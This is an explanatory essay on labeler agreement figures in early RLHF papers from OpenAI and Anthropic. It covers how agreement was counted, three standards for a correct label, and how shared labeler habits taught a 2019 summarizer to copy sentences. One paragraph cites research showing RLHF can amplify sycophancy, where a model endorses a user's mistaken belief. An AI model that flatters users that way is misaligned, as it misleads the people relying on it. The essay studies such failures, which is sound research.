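# Labeler agreement figures in early RLHF papers and what they established

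## Preference labels, agreement rates and three meanings of a correct label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which of several outputs is better. Companies that use it pay people, called labelers, to make these judgments, and labelers often disagree. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published four RLHF papers that reported how often labelers agreed with one another or with the researchers. The best-known figures are about 73% to 77%, from OpenAI's work on summarization and the instruction-following model InstructGPT, and about 63%, from Anthropic's work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant.

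If a paper reports that its labelers agreed 73% of the time, then two people made the same choice in 73% of comparisons. Whether that figure also measures how many labels were correct depends on which people the researchers compared and on what makes a label correct.

### From labels to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a model was trained to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers read a post and two summaries of it and pick the better summary, a judgment called a comparison. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to predict the labelers' picks. Finally, the model being trained to summarize, called the policy, writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as.

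The reward model gives each output $y$ a number $r(y)$. Training adjusts these numbers so that the gap between two outputs matches how often labelers prefer one to the other:

$$P(\text{labeler prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The only target in this formula is the labeler's choice. Suppose there are many similar pairs, each with one sound output and one flawed output. If labelers are careless and pick the sound output 75% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 1.1 higher, and the policy still moves in the right direction. If the flaw appeals to labelers and they pick the flawed output 75% of the time, the reward model learns to score the flawed output about 1.1 higher. Random mistakes therefore mostly weaken the training signal, but when most labelers make the same mistake, the reward model learns to score the flaw as if it were quality.

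In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues report what looks like a case of this. Their summarization model ended up mostly copying whole sentences from the source text. Part of their explanation was that checking for copied text is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate, so labelers who relied on that check rewarded copying. The labelers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones, but the researchers had a different notion of quality in mind.

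Some theory now supports this worry. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study one shared error, a preference for answers that endorse the user's mistaken belief. They prove that light training against a reward model increases such endorsement if the reward model scores endorsing answers higher, on average, than answers that correct the user. They trace that difference in scores to bias in the comparisons.

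### How to count agreement

An agreement rate is the share of comparisons labeled by two people on which both choose the same output. Most comparisons in the OpenAI datasets have only one label, so the rate comes from a smaller set of shared comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, gives cost as the reason for collecting only one label for most comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues preferred to spend their labelers' time on new comparisons.

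If one of the two people chooses between two outputs by flipping a coin, they will agree 50% of the time on average, whatever the other person does. A rate of 75% is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With four outputs, as in the 2019 paper, chance is 25%.

The papers report rates for three pairings of judges:

- Labeler-labeler agreement compares two people whom the company pays to label.
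- Labeler-researcher agreement compares a labeler with an author or staff member who labels the same items as a check.
- Researcher-researcher agreement compares two such authors or staff members, and gives some idea of how hard the task is for the people who designed it.

The same opinions can produce very different agreement rates depending on how ties are treated. Suppose a labeler and a researcher each judge the same ten pairs of summaries, and either may call a tie. They choose the same summary in six pairs and opposite summaries in two. In the other two pairs, the labeler calls a tie and the researcher picks a summary. Six matches out of ten is 60%. If the researcher drops every pair in which either person called a tie, the rate is six out of eight, or 75%. If the interface had no tie option and the labeler chose by coin flip in the two tied pairs, there would be one more match on average,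 for a rate of 70%.

Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons in which either person expressed indifference from their published agreement figures. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues kept a comparison in the dataset only if the labeler expressed more than the weakest available preference. Both rules remove some of the closest comparisons, so the published rates probably describe somewhat easier comparisons than the ones labelers faced.

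A more basic limit is that the agreement rate can be the same whether labelers usually pick the sound output or the flawed one. In the earlier example, two labelers who each independently pick the sound output 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of comparisons, as do two who each independently pick the flawed output 75% of the time.

### Three standards for a correct label

A preference label can be correct even when the output it favors is wrong. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown. If both answers to a math problem are wrong, a labeler can still be right to prefer the one with the smaller mistake. The labeler's choice between the outputs can be judged by at least three standards.

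A label can be correct in the sense that it matches what the researchers would choose. Stiennon and colleagues adopt this standard explicitly. They define their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. Their instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to matching its style. If a labeler prefers a summary that imitates the writer's voice but misses the point over one that conveys the main point in flat prose, the label is wrong by this standard, even if the labeler sincerely enjoyed the chosen summary more.

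Labeler-researcher agreement measures this kind of correctness directly, and Stiennon and colleagues describe the comparison with their own choices as a way to assess "labeler accuracy". But researchers also disagree with each other, so there is often no single answer to what they would choose. Researcher-researcher agreement shows how serious this problem is. Labeler-labeler agreement is only indirect evidence of correctness, since labelers could share a habit that the researchers would reject.

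Not every paper treats the researchers' judgments as the standard. Bai and colleagues mostly let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so by the paper's own account of the task, a labeler who disagreed with a researcher was not necessarily wrong.

A correct label can mean **the one the labeler would choose with more time or information**. A labeler might prefer the longer, more detailed of two product descriptions, but pick the short one after learning that the text had to fit on a small package. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the InstructGPT labelers could not see where a customer would use an output and, with only the prompt to go on, might misjudge what the customer wanted.

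None of the three pairings tests this standard, because each compares two different people's choices. The natural test is to give the same labeler the same comparison again, either after a delay or with the missing information supplied.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels would fail such a test because the labelers had no settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave close to random answers on some issues. In their experiments on two existing datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They expect labelers' preferences to be stable where one output is clearly better. They also note that a labeler who always reads "helpful"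 as "informative" will answer consistently but may still be judging something other than what the researchers meant.

One figure in the summarization paper is loosely relevant to this standard. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the main subset, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. This suggests that some disagreement arises because one person notices something the other missed, but it could also mean that one person persuaded the other. The figure also comes from researchers, who may reconsider differently from labelers.

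Extra time would also matter if labelers' judgments shift with their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a labeler's state during a session systematically distort labels, and that the distortion carries over into the reward model. If the same conditions shifted many labelers' judgments in the same direction, their agreement rate would not fall and might well rise.

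Some labels are right or wrong as a matter of fact, regardless of who is judging. Bai and colleagues report that their labelers often preferred responses with non-functional web addresses, even though the instructions told them that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers had not expected labelers to do much fact-checking. If two responses differ only in that one cites a working address and the other a dead one, a label preferring the response with the dead address is wrong, and anyone can confirm this by opening the link.

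Agreement among people is weak evidence that their labels are factually correct. Even perfect agreement can't rule out errors, because two labelers may both reward the dead link. If a fact settles which of two outputs is better and two labelers choose differently, one of them must be wrong, so low agreement can show that labels of this kind contain errors. Agreement between a labeler and a researcher tests factual correctness only if the researcher has checked the facts, because the evidence comes from that check.

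This standard applies more fully to some tasks than to others. Lambert describes domains such as mathematics, where developers can build comparisons automatically by using a correct answer as the chosen output and an incorrect one as the rejected output. In open-ended conversation, facts usually only partly determine which response is better. A response with a dead link might still be better overall if the alternative ignores what the user asked.

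These standards all assume that a label can be wrong. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that this possibility depends on the role designers give labelers. In his account, labelers may extend the designers' own judgment, which corresponds to the researcher standard; provide evidence about facts or a community's preferences; or have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave. Coyne considers agreement rates a suitable check when labelers extend the designers' judgment or report on facts, since agreement then suggests that their judgments are converging. He considers them unsuitable when labelers represent a population's preferences or exercise authority, because a divided population should produce divided labels.

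That seems right about where disagreement counts as error. On facts, though, agreement supports the labels only to the extent that labelers make their mistakes independently, and their mistakes about the dead links may well not have been independent.

### The reported figures

The table gives the main rates from the four papers, rounded to whole percentages.

| Paper | Pairing | Agreement rate | Chance level |
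|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Labeler-labeler | 38% (positive-sentiment task), 46% (Reddit summaries) | 25% |
| | Labeler-researcher | 44% (sentiment), 38% (summaries) | 25% |
| | Researcher-researcher | 62% (sentiment), 61% (summaries) | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeler-labeler | 72% (training data) | 50% |
| | Labeler-researcher | 77% (one subset), about 73% (training data) | 50% |
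| | Researcher-researcher | 73% (same subset as the 77%) | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labeler-labeler | 73% (labelers who produced training data), 77% (labelers who did not) | 50% |
| Bai and colleagues | Labeler-researcher | About 63% | 50% |

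## The 2019 fine-tuning paper: low agreement between labelers and authors

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book in either a positive or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for each style task, while the main summarization models used 60,000.

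### How Scale AI collected the labels

OpenAI bought the labels from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and gave it short written instructions for each task and about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had labeled themselves. For Reddit posts, the instructions described a good summary as one that is useful, accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that includes information that isn't in the post. They did not mention copying.

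In each comparison, a labeler read the text and picked the best of four outputs. Offering four outputs instead of two yields more information for the time a labeler spends reading the text. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model changed.

Scale handled quality control. It trained a small group of trusted labelers on the task, had them judge a large number of outputs from the original model, and kept the items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these benchmark items into its freelance labelers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019), OpenAI's tasks were unusual in being both subjective and urgent, and Scale needed a way to maintain quality without having labelers check one another's work.

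A freelancer therefore passed by agreeing with the trusted labelers on items those labelers found clear. This should catch carelessness, but it would miss a misunderstanding that the trusted labelers shared, unless Scale also compared their answers with the researchers' labels, which it did only sometimes.

### What the researchers measured

During data collection, 5% of the comparisons were each answered by five different labelers. Afterwards, for the positive-sentiment and Reddit tasks, the researchers sampled 100 of these comparisons and had two of the paper's authors label each one. They did not report agreement for the other two tasks.

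The two researchers agreed with each other just over 60% of the time, but with labelers only 44% of the time on sentiment and 38% on summaries. These rates have margins of 5 percentage points, and the table's rates for pairs of labelers have margins of 2 points. All of them need converting before comparison with the two-option rates in later papers.

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text contradicts them. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which researchers agreed with labelers, but the appendix gives the same numbers for agreement between pairs of labelers. The appendix is probably right, since it lists every pairing with its margin of error, and reading the wrong row of that table would produce the sentence in the main text. Anyone who cites the paper for "46% agreement with researchers" on summaries is probably citing agreement among labelers.

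Ziegler and colleagues point out that these comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs are similar, as they often are when one model wrote all four. They therefore do not treat the researchers' own 60% agreement as a sign of carelessness. Two people who understand the task in the same way can disagree about whether an accurate summary that misses a main point is better than a complete one that repeats itself.

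This makes about 61%, rather than 100%, the natural benchmark for the labelers. Their agreement with the researchers was about halfway between chance and the rate at which researchers agreed with each other on sentiment, but only a little over a third of the way on summaries. The authors concluded that the data contained "a significant amount of signal" but was lower in quality than their own labels.

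A coding error showed that the reward model had learned at least one rule in the instructions from the labels. Under the sentiment instructions, labelers were to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. When a bug reversed the sign of the reward, the language model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

If labelers applied the researchers' criteria but made more random mistakes than the researchers did, a labeler should agree with a researcher more often than with another labeler, because the researcher would add fewer mistakes to the pair. The sentiment figures fit this pattern, since labelers agreed with researchers 44% of the time and with each other 38% of the time. On summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 38% of the time and with each other 46% of the time, as one would expect if labelers shared a criterion that the researchers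 did not. But neither gap is much bigger than its margin of error, so this is only weak evidence.

The sample also included only comparisons of output from the original model, before any training on human feedback, and that model rarely copied. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), about 96% of the sentences in the original model's Reddit summaries did not appear in the source post, compared with 29% after training. The agreement rates therefore reveal little about how labelers judged the copied summaries that came to dominate later comparisons.

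### Why copied summaries won

The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though it usually skipped greetings and other uninformative openings. Labelers preferred its summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred an even simpler method, taking the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

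Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The original model sometimes copied, and those summaries were usually accurate. Labelers rewarded accuracy, as instructed, so the model copied more. The researchers checked this by reading 30 summaries from each dataset and counting those that made only claims supported by the source. The trained model had 26 accurate summaries on Reddit and 29 on news. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries had 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging unrelated sentences. If summaries are judged only on accuracy, labelers who preferred the copied summary to that model's were usually right.

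Labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people, though OpenAI reports that its researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. By that standard, many of these labels were wrong. The researchers blamed the labelers' shortcut of checking for copied text, which they summarized as "if the summary copies, then select it."

The researchers inferred this rule from the labelers' choices and did not report seeing anyone use it. Some of the human-written summaries were also bad. One Reddit user had summarized a long post about a favorite musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The trained model copied a few sentences from near the start of the post, and a careful labeler could easily prefer that summary.

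Later evidence suggests the labelers' preferences on news articles were better justified than the 2019 team believed. Stiennon and colleagues used more closely supervised labelers, who also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers examined a sample of 143 of these judgments and looked closely at 20 in which the labeler strongly favored the opening sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, perhaps because its writer assumed readers had seen the headline. In 10, it added information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' preferences were reasonable.

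The evidence for the shortcut explanation is stronger on Reddit. In 2019, labelers preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In the 2020 evaluations, simple copying methods did poorly on Reddit posts. Better-trained labelers are one likely reason, but they may not account for the whole difference, because Stiennon and colleagues had also removed very short human-written summaries from the dataset, which made the remaining ones harder to beat.

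Weak quality control would have made the shortcut harder to catch. OpenAI collected summarization labels while the model was training, and each label typically arrived about 30 minutes after the sample was generated. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished, and they acknowledge that they failed to detect and penalize the labelers' reliance on copying.

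Agreement among labelers would have been a poor warning sign. Labelers agreed with each other more often on Reddit summaries than on sentiment, yet the summarization labels taught the model behavior the researchers did not want. Agreement between labelers and researchers would have been a somewhat better sign, since it was lower on summaries.

### Testing a model with the labelers who trained it

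To compare two summarization models, Ziegler and colleagues generated a summary from each for 1,024 texts, shuffled the order, and asked three of Scale's labelers to choose between them. A majority vote decided which model won each text. The labelers came from the same pool that had supplied the training data, and the researchers call this kind of evaluation "perilous".

They reason that if the labelers who supplied the training data prefer the trained model, such a test shows only that the reward model and the policy have fitted those labelers' preferences well. It doesn't show whether the labelers were judging what the researchers cared about. Training also rewards the policy for exploiting any quirk in how the labelers work, and judges with the same quirk will count the result as an improvement.

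Taking a majority vote does not solve this, because it averages out individual errors but makes a shared habit look stronger. Suppose each labeler independently picks the copied summary 75% of the time because copying is quick to check. A majority of three will pick it about 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues accordingly describe their model's 96% win rate over human-written Reddit summaries as worrying, although it looks like one of their best results.

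Human evaluation still had advantages over automatic metrics. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah praised the paper for using human judges, which he considered significantly more robust than any automated metric. The usual metric for summaries, ROUGE, measures how much their wording overlaps with a human-written reference. The model trained to imitate human summaries got a higher ROUGE score than the one trained only on human feedback, despite making far more factual errors. But human judges are much less useful as an independent check if they also supplied the training labels, a detail that is easy to miss. The newsletter's summary of the paper, for example, called them "external examiners".

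The researchers could have relied on their own judgments instead. They routinely labeled outputs to check their models, because they knew they would try to do the task honestly, but they felt uneasy about publishing the results. The only results they published from their own labeling were the counts of accurate summaries. They also included samples from the models so that readers could judge for themselves.

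"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also suggested changing the task. Instead of choosing the best summary, a labeler could describe what is wrong with one or propose a correction. Two people might disagree about which flaw is worst but accept that each has found a real one, so agreement should rise and poor work should be easier to spot. This would probably help with ambiguous comparisons, but it would help less with copying unless the instructions also explained that a summary can be bad even if every sentence in it is accurate.

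In OpenAI's next summarization paper, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, addressed this problem by collecting labels in large batches between training runs, as the earlier paper had recommended. They also worked much more closely with labelers, which included monitoring labeler-researcher agreement throughout the project.

*Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020) appears to have used the same labelers to train and test its model. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed this out in a comment on a LessWrong post about the paper, adding that a model tuned on someone's choices will suit that person better than one that wasn't. Monitoring agreement between labelers and researchers partly answers this objection, because labelers who choose as the researchers would are a reasonable guide to what the researchers want. But the two groups still disagreed on about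 a quarter of comparisons, and any consistent pattern in those disagreements could affect both the model and its test scores.

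## Summarization from human feedback (2020): agreement with researchers as the measure of accuracy

In the blog post *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, OpenAI's researchers said that labelers on the 2019 project had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. For the 2020 project, they wrote down what they meant by a good summary, taught it to the labelers, and kept checking whether the labelers made the choices the researchers would have made. They used agreement to manage the project well before they published it as a statistic, which affects how to read their best-known figure, 77%.

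### Hiring and training for agreement

The researchers first compared many pairs of summaries themselves, then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed the disagreements. After that, they wrote instructions for a larger group. Stiennon and colleagues describe the later steps in an appendix. These steps became stricter as the project went on.

About 80 contractors took part, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, one of which was Scale AI. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they had no financial reason to rush. Each new labeler started with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the labeler found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who met a minimum threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers' choices.

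Labelers who passed went on to large batches of real comparisons. Before seeing a post, a labeler read its summaries and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposes ambiguities that someone who already knows the story can easily miss. The labeler then read the post and compared the summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a pool shared with other labelers. The researchers used the answers to these questions as a rough measure of quality and showed labelers where they had disagreed. The researchers also occasionally labeled comparisons themselves to measure how often each labeler agreed with them. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The researchers kept good labelers for the whole project and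 dismissed the weakest.

Agreement with the researchers was a condition of getting the job, and probably of keeping it. The published rate is partly a product of selecting labelers who agreed with the researchers and then training them to agree more. A new person who read the same instructions would probably have agreed less often, but the size of the difference is unknown because the researchers published neither the passing threshold nor the share of candidates who failed.

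Screening can also make a group look better than it is, because some candidates pass by luck. A candidate who agrees with the researchers 72% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of passing a test of 50 comparisons with a pass mark of 38. A passing score is at least 76%, but after hiring, that candidate would still agree only 72% of the time on average. The published figures seem to come mostly from comparisons that labelers did as part of their work, so this inflation should be small.

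To get useful labels that follow its own definition of quality, a company has good reason to hire people who can apply that definition. But this selection matters if someone cites the 77% as a finding about how much people in general agree on what makes a good summary.

### The measurement rule and the headline figures

Stiennon and colleagues calculated agreement only from which summary each person preferred. They dropped ties, which tends to raise the agreement rate, and ignored how confident each person was.

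Agreement rates that ignore confidence overstate how much people disagree. On the 9-point scale, two people who mark 1 and 9 are certain of opposite views, while two who mark 4 and 6 each have only a slight preference, but both pairs count as one full disagreement.

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, plus or minus 2 points, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, plus or minus 4. Both figures come from comparisons between two summaries by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers chose this subset because they had labeled more comparisons in it than in any other.

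It is tempting to conclude that the contractors were better at the task than the people who designed it, but the margins of error don't support this. Each margin is one standard error, so a 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction. For researcher-researcher agreement, that interval runs from about 65% to 81%, roughly what one would get from only 115 or so independent comparisons. The gap between the two rates has its own standard error:

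$$\sqrt{2^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

The gap is only 4 points, so it could easily be chance. At the same 95% level, a labeler might agree with a researcher at most about 5 points less often than another researcher would. This is a big improvement on 2019, when labelers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other.

In the same subset, when at least three labelers judged a comparison, their majority choice matched a researcher's choice 84% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. That is 11 points higher than the rate at which two researchers agreed with each other, and the difference is about twice its standard error. The majority choice of a small group of contractors therefore seems to predict a researcher's choice better than a colleague's choice does.

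The figure suggests that the researchers shared roughly the same idea of a good summary and sometimes made mistakes when applying it. If their ideas had been very different, no group of labelers could have matched them this well. The rate of about 95% after researchers had discussed a comparison also supports this, although discussion can change people's minds too. Two individual labelers agreed on this subset only 69% of the time, which is surprisingly low compared with the other two pairings.

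The researchers estimated that labelers agreed with them about 73% of the time, plus or minus 3, on the data that trained the reward model. This is an average over all labelers, weighted by the number of comparisons each one did. Someone dismissed early would barely affect it, so it is appropriate for describing the dataset but doesn't show how many people could not do the task to the researchers' satisfaction.

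Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training data. The researchers took this to mean that combining several people's labels would give more reliable labels. Where enough labelers had judged the same comparison, taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeler had matched the researcher 72% of the time independently of the others, the majority would have matched about 81%. The gain was smaller either because labelers sometimes made the same mistake or because some comparisons were too close for anyone to judge reliably, and it isn't possible to tell which from these rates.

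### Less agreement on the trained model's summaries

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The easiest comparisons were between a human-written summary and one from a model trained only to imitate such summaries. The hardest were between two summaries from the same model after training on human feedback, and researchers agreed with each other on these only about 65% of the time.

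Stiennon and colleagues also published agreement rates for pairs of summaries from a single model. The table shows how often a labeler agreed with another labeler, with the majority of a group of other labelers, and with the larger of the project's two main reward models. Margins are one standard error.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Another labeler | Majority of other labelers | Reward model |
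|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, imitation only | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 70.8% ± 1.8 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, imitation only | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, trained with feedback | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |

Labelers agreed about equally often on summaries from the two imitation models, even though one model was five times the size of the other. Agreement fell with feedback training, from 70.8% to 60.4%. On a chance-corrected scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it halved from 0.42 to 0.21.

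The drop in labeler-labeler agreement is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so on its own it is suggestive at best. The drop in agreement with the reward model is a little over 7 points, about three times its standard error, but the reward model may also be less reliable on these summaries. Training pushes a policy toward summaries that a reward model scores highly, including any that it scores too highly. The low agreement rate among researchers on the same kind of comparison is better evidence that the choices were harder.

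A plausible reason is that once a model has stopped making gross errors, two of its summaries of the same post tend to be similar and often differ mainly in emphasis. If so, labels become less reliable as the model improves. A team that keeps collecting comparisons from its latest model will need more labels to learn the same amount, and an agreement rate from early in the project will overstate the quality of its newest data. The 77% figure has this problem because it comes from summaries by a much weaker model than the project's final one.

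In one example of a hard comparison from the paper, seven labelers compared two summaries of a Reddit post by a woman about trying on wedding dresses. One summary said she was having doubts, which she never explicitly wrote. The other contained no errors but missed the essence of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the incomplete one.

The seven labelers form 21 pairs, and only nine of those pairs, or 43%, agree. A researcher who preferred the inaccurate summary would agree with 57% of the labelers, and one who preferred the incomplete summary would agree with 43%. All seven labelers could have read the post carefully, noticed both flaws and still split this way, because they had to decide which flaw was worse.

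The written instructions don't settle which summary is better. They list essence first among the qualities of a good summary and accuracy a little further down, and qualities near the top generally count for more, which favors the inaccurate summary. But they also state that there are no fixed rules for trading one quality against another, and that labelers will learn how to do this through practice and feedback. Checking the facts would show that the claim about doubts is unsupported, but not whether that error is worse than missing the point. With the usual single label, the dataset would have recorded a win for whichever summary that labeler preferred.

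The researchers picked this example from ten closely divided comparisons because it illustrates the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it is not typical. But it does make it easier to believe their explanation that much of the noise in the labels came from comparisons that were "quite difficult and subjective".

### What the researchers took agreement to show

It makes sense to call agreement with the researchers accuracy, since their judgments set the standard. The labelers matched a researcher's choice about as often as another researcher did, which is probably about as much as anyone could expect from a single labeler.

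Stiennon and colleagues also cite agreement as a check that labelers' preferences "reflect a real quality difference". Agreement well above 50% shows that something about the summaries, not chance, drove labelers' choices. It doesn't by itself show that this was quality, because the researchers had taught the labelers what to look for. If they had decided that every good summary must be written in the first person, trained labelers on that rule, and dismissed those who ignored it, agreement would have been very high. The labels would have reflected a real difference between summaries, but many readers would not have called it a difference in quality.

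The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. This is a reasonable definition, and most people would probably accept it as a description of what summaries are for. The agreement rates give no additional reason to accept it.

The same point applies to the project's main result, that labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones. In *on learning to summarize* (2020), which expands the earlier comment about testing a model with the labelers who trained it, nostalgebraist argues that this result establishes very little, because "if you train on what they like, they like the result more."

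That objection is logically right but seems to understate the result. The researchers had spent months shaping the labelers' preferences, so these were not arbitrary, and the two groups agreed about 73% of the time on these evaluations. Training a model that satisfied both groups was progress, since the 2019 project had not done so. But the evaluation could not test the definition of a good summary, because the training labels, the test labels and the check on both all depended on that definition.

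In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, OpenAI acknowledged that the method can train a model toward a well-defined behavior but cannot determine what that behavior should be. OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020), a short document released with the smaller model, lists the researchers among four sources of bias, along with the human feedback and two other sets of training data. It notes that the researchers' decisions about selecting and training labelers influenced how the model behaves.

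The blog post and the model card differ on how hard it was to define the task. In the blog post, the team called deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward". In the model card, they wrote that it "may seem straightforward" but depends on priorities and assumptions. The wedding-dress comparison supports the model card. Even for a task as modest as summarizing a Reddit post, with a written definition and trained labelers, the researchers had to leave the balance between accuracy and coverage to each person's judgment.

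"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also says that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate "gold standard" when people might disagree about how a model should behave. It suggests instead that people from the groups a technology will affect should help define good behavior and work as labelers. In such a project, high agreement with the researchers could even be a bad sign, because the hiring process might have screened out the people whose views the project was supposed to include.

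Early readers mostly took the figures as evidence of good data. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, one reviewer found the comparison between researcher and labeler agreement useful for "calibrating the quality of the labeling". Rohin Shah, commenting on a LessWrong post about the paper, described the work on agreement as part of an effort to ensure high data quality. One of his main conclusions was that data quality had become very important.

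It is less clear how much the better labels contributed to the better model. Since 2019, the team had changed the labelers, the size of the models and the way it collected data, without testing each change separately. In the comments under *on learning to summarize*, the writer Gwern described trying the earlier method on music. He was the only labeler, so nobody else could have misunderstood what he wanted, but the training still worked poorly. He suspected that his reward model was too small to pick up what he liked. Another commenter guessed that label quality and model size both explained OpenAI's improvement. Gwern's experience is a single informal case, but it shows that a labeler who knows exactly what the designer wants is not enough to make the method work.

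### Other checks on the labels

Several of the project's other measurements bear on whether the labels were correct, and some of them are more direct than the agreement rates.

In one comparison, labelers edited existing summaries to improve them, and a different labeler then compared the original with the edited version without knowing which was which. The second labeler preferred the edited version 86% of the time. This is closer to a test with a known answer than most of the project's comparisons, although that answer is only one labeler's judgment of what counts as an improvement. The result suggests that other labelers usually noticed when a summary had a specific, fixable flaw.

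However, labelers preferred the edited version 89% of the time when the edit lengthened the summary and only 76% of the time when it shortened it. The averages imply that about three-quarters of the edits added length. The gap may exist because adding a missing fact is a more obvious improvement than cutting a needless phrase, or because labelers somewhat liked length in itself.

OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* also reported that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the trained models therefore wrote summaries of the maximum permitted length. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones from 70% to 65%. If the researchers had not shared this preference, the labelers would have been rewarding the wrong thing.

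The agreement tables suggest that the researchers shared the labelers' preference for longer summaries. In the subset with the most researcher labels, researchers chose the longer summary 55.5% of the time and labelers chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers' figure has a margin of more than 4 points, so a modest difference is still possible, but there is no sign that labelers cared more about length than the researchers did. By the researchers' standard, many of the labels that favored longer summaries were probably correct, though someone who wanted brief summaries would disagree.

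Combining labels by majority vote can strengthen a leaning that labelers share. In the same subset, the majority chose the longer summary 61% of the time, compared with 54% for individual labelers. For summaries from the feedback-trained model, the corresponding figures were 80% and 56%. The 80% figure has a margin of 9 points and appears to rest on about 20 comparisons, so it is not strong evidence.

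Stiennon and colleagues made similar measurements of copying, the behavior that had spoiled the 2019 summaries. They scored each summary by how many of its two-word sequences appeared in the same order in the post. Researchers chose the summary with more copied text 62% of the time, and labelers did so 58% of the time. The labelers on this project evidently did not favor copying more than the researchers did, at least on summaries from the imitation model.

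Training on feedback also did not bring back the copying seen in 2019. About 46% of the two-word sequences in the larger feedback-trained model's summaries came from the post, compared with 49% for the imitation model of the same size. The smaller feedback-trained model copied slightly more than the imitation model of its size, 53% against 49%. Closer supervision of labelers is a natural explanation for the change since 2019, but better starting models may also have helped.

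The most direct check was the inspection of news summaries described earlier, in which the researchers found good reasons for the labelers to prefer an article's first three sentences. Those sentences also beat the learned models, so a NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* asked whether the models were ineffective on news or the dataset had problems. The inspection suggested that the problem was the dataset.

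The human-written "summaries" in this dataset are highlights that news sites print beside their stories, which helps explain their omissions and additions. The researchers focused on 20 cases in which a labeler rated the opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the human-written summaries on a 7-point scale. Leaving out those cases would have raised the human-written summaries' score, relative to the opening sentences, by about half a point. The opening sentences were also about 50% longer, which explained part of their advantage, but they still scored slightly higher after the researchers adjusted for length.

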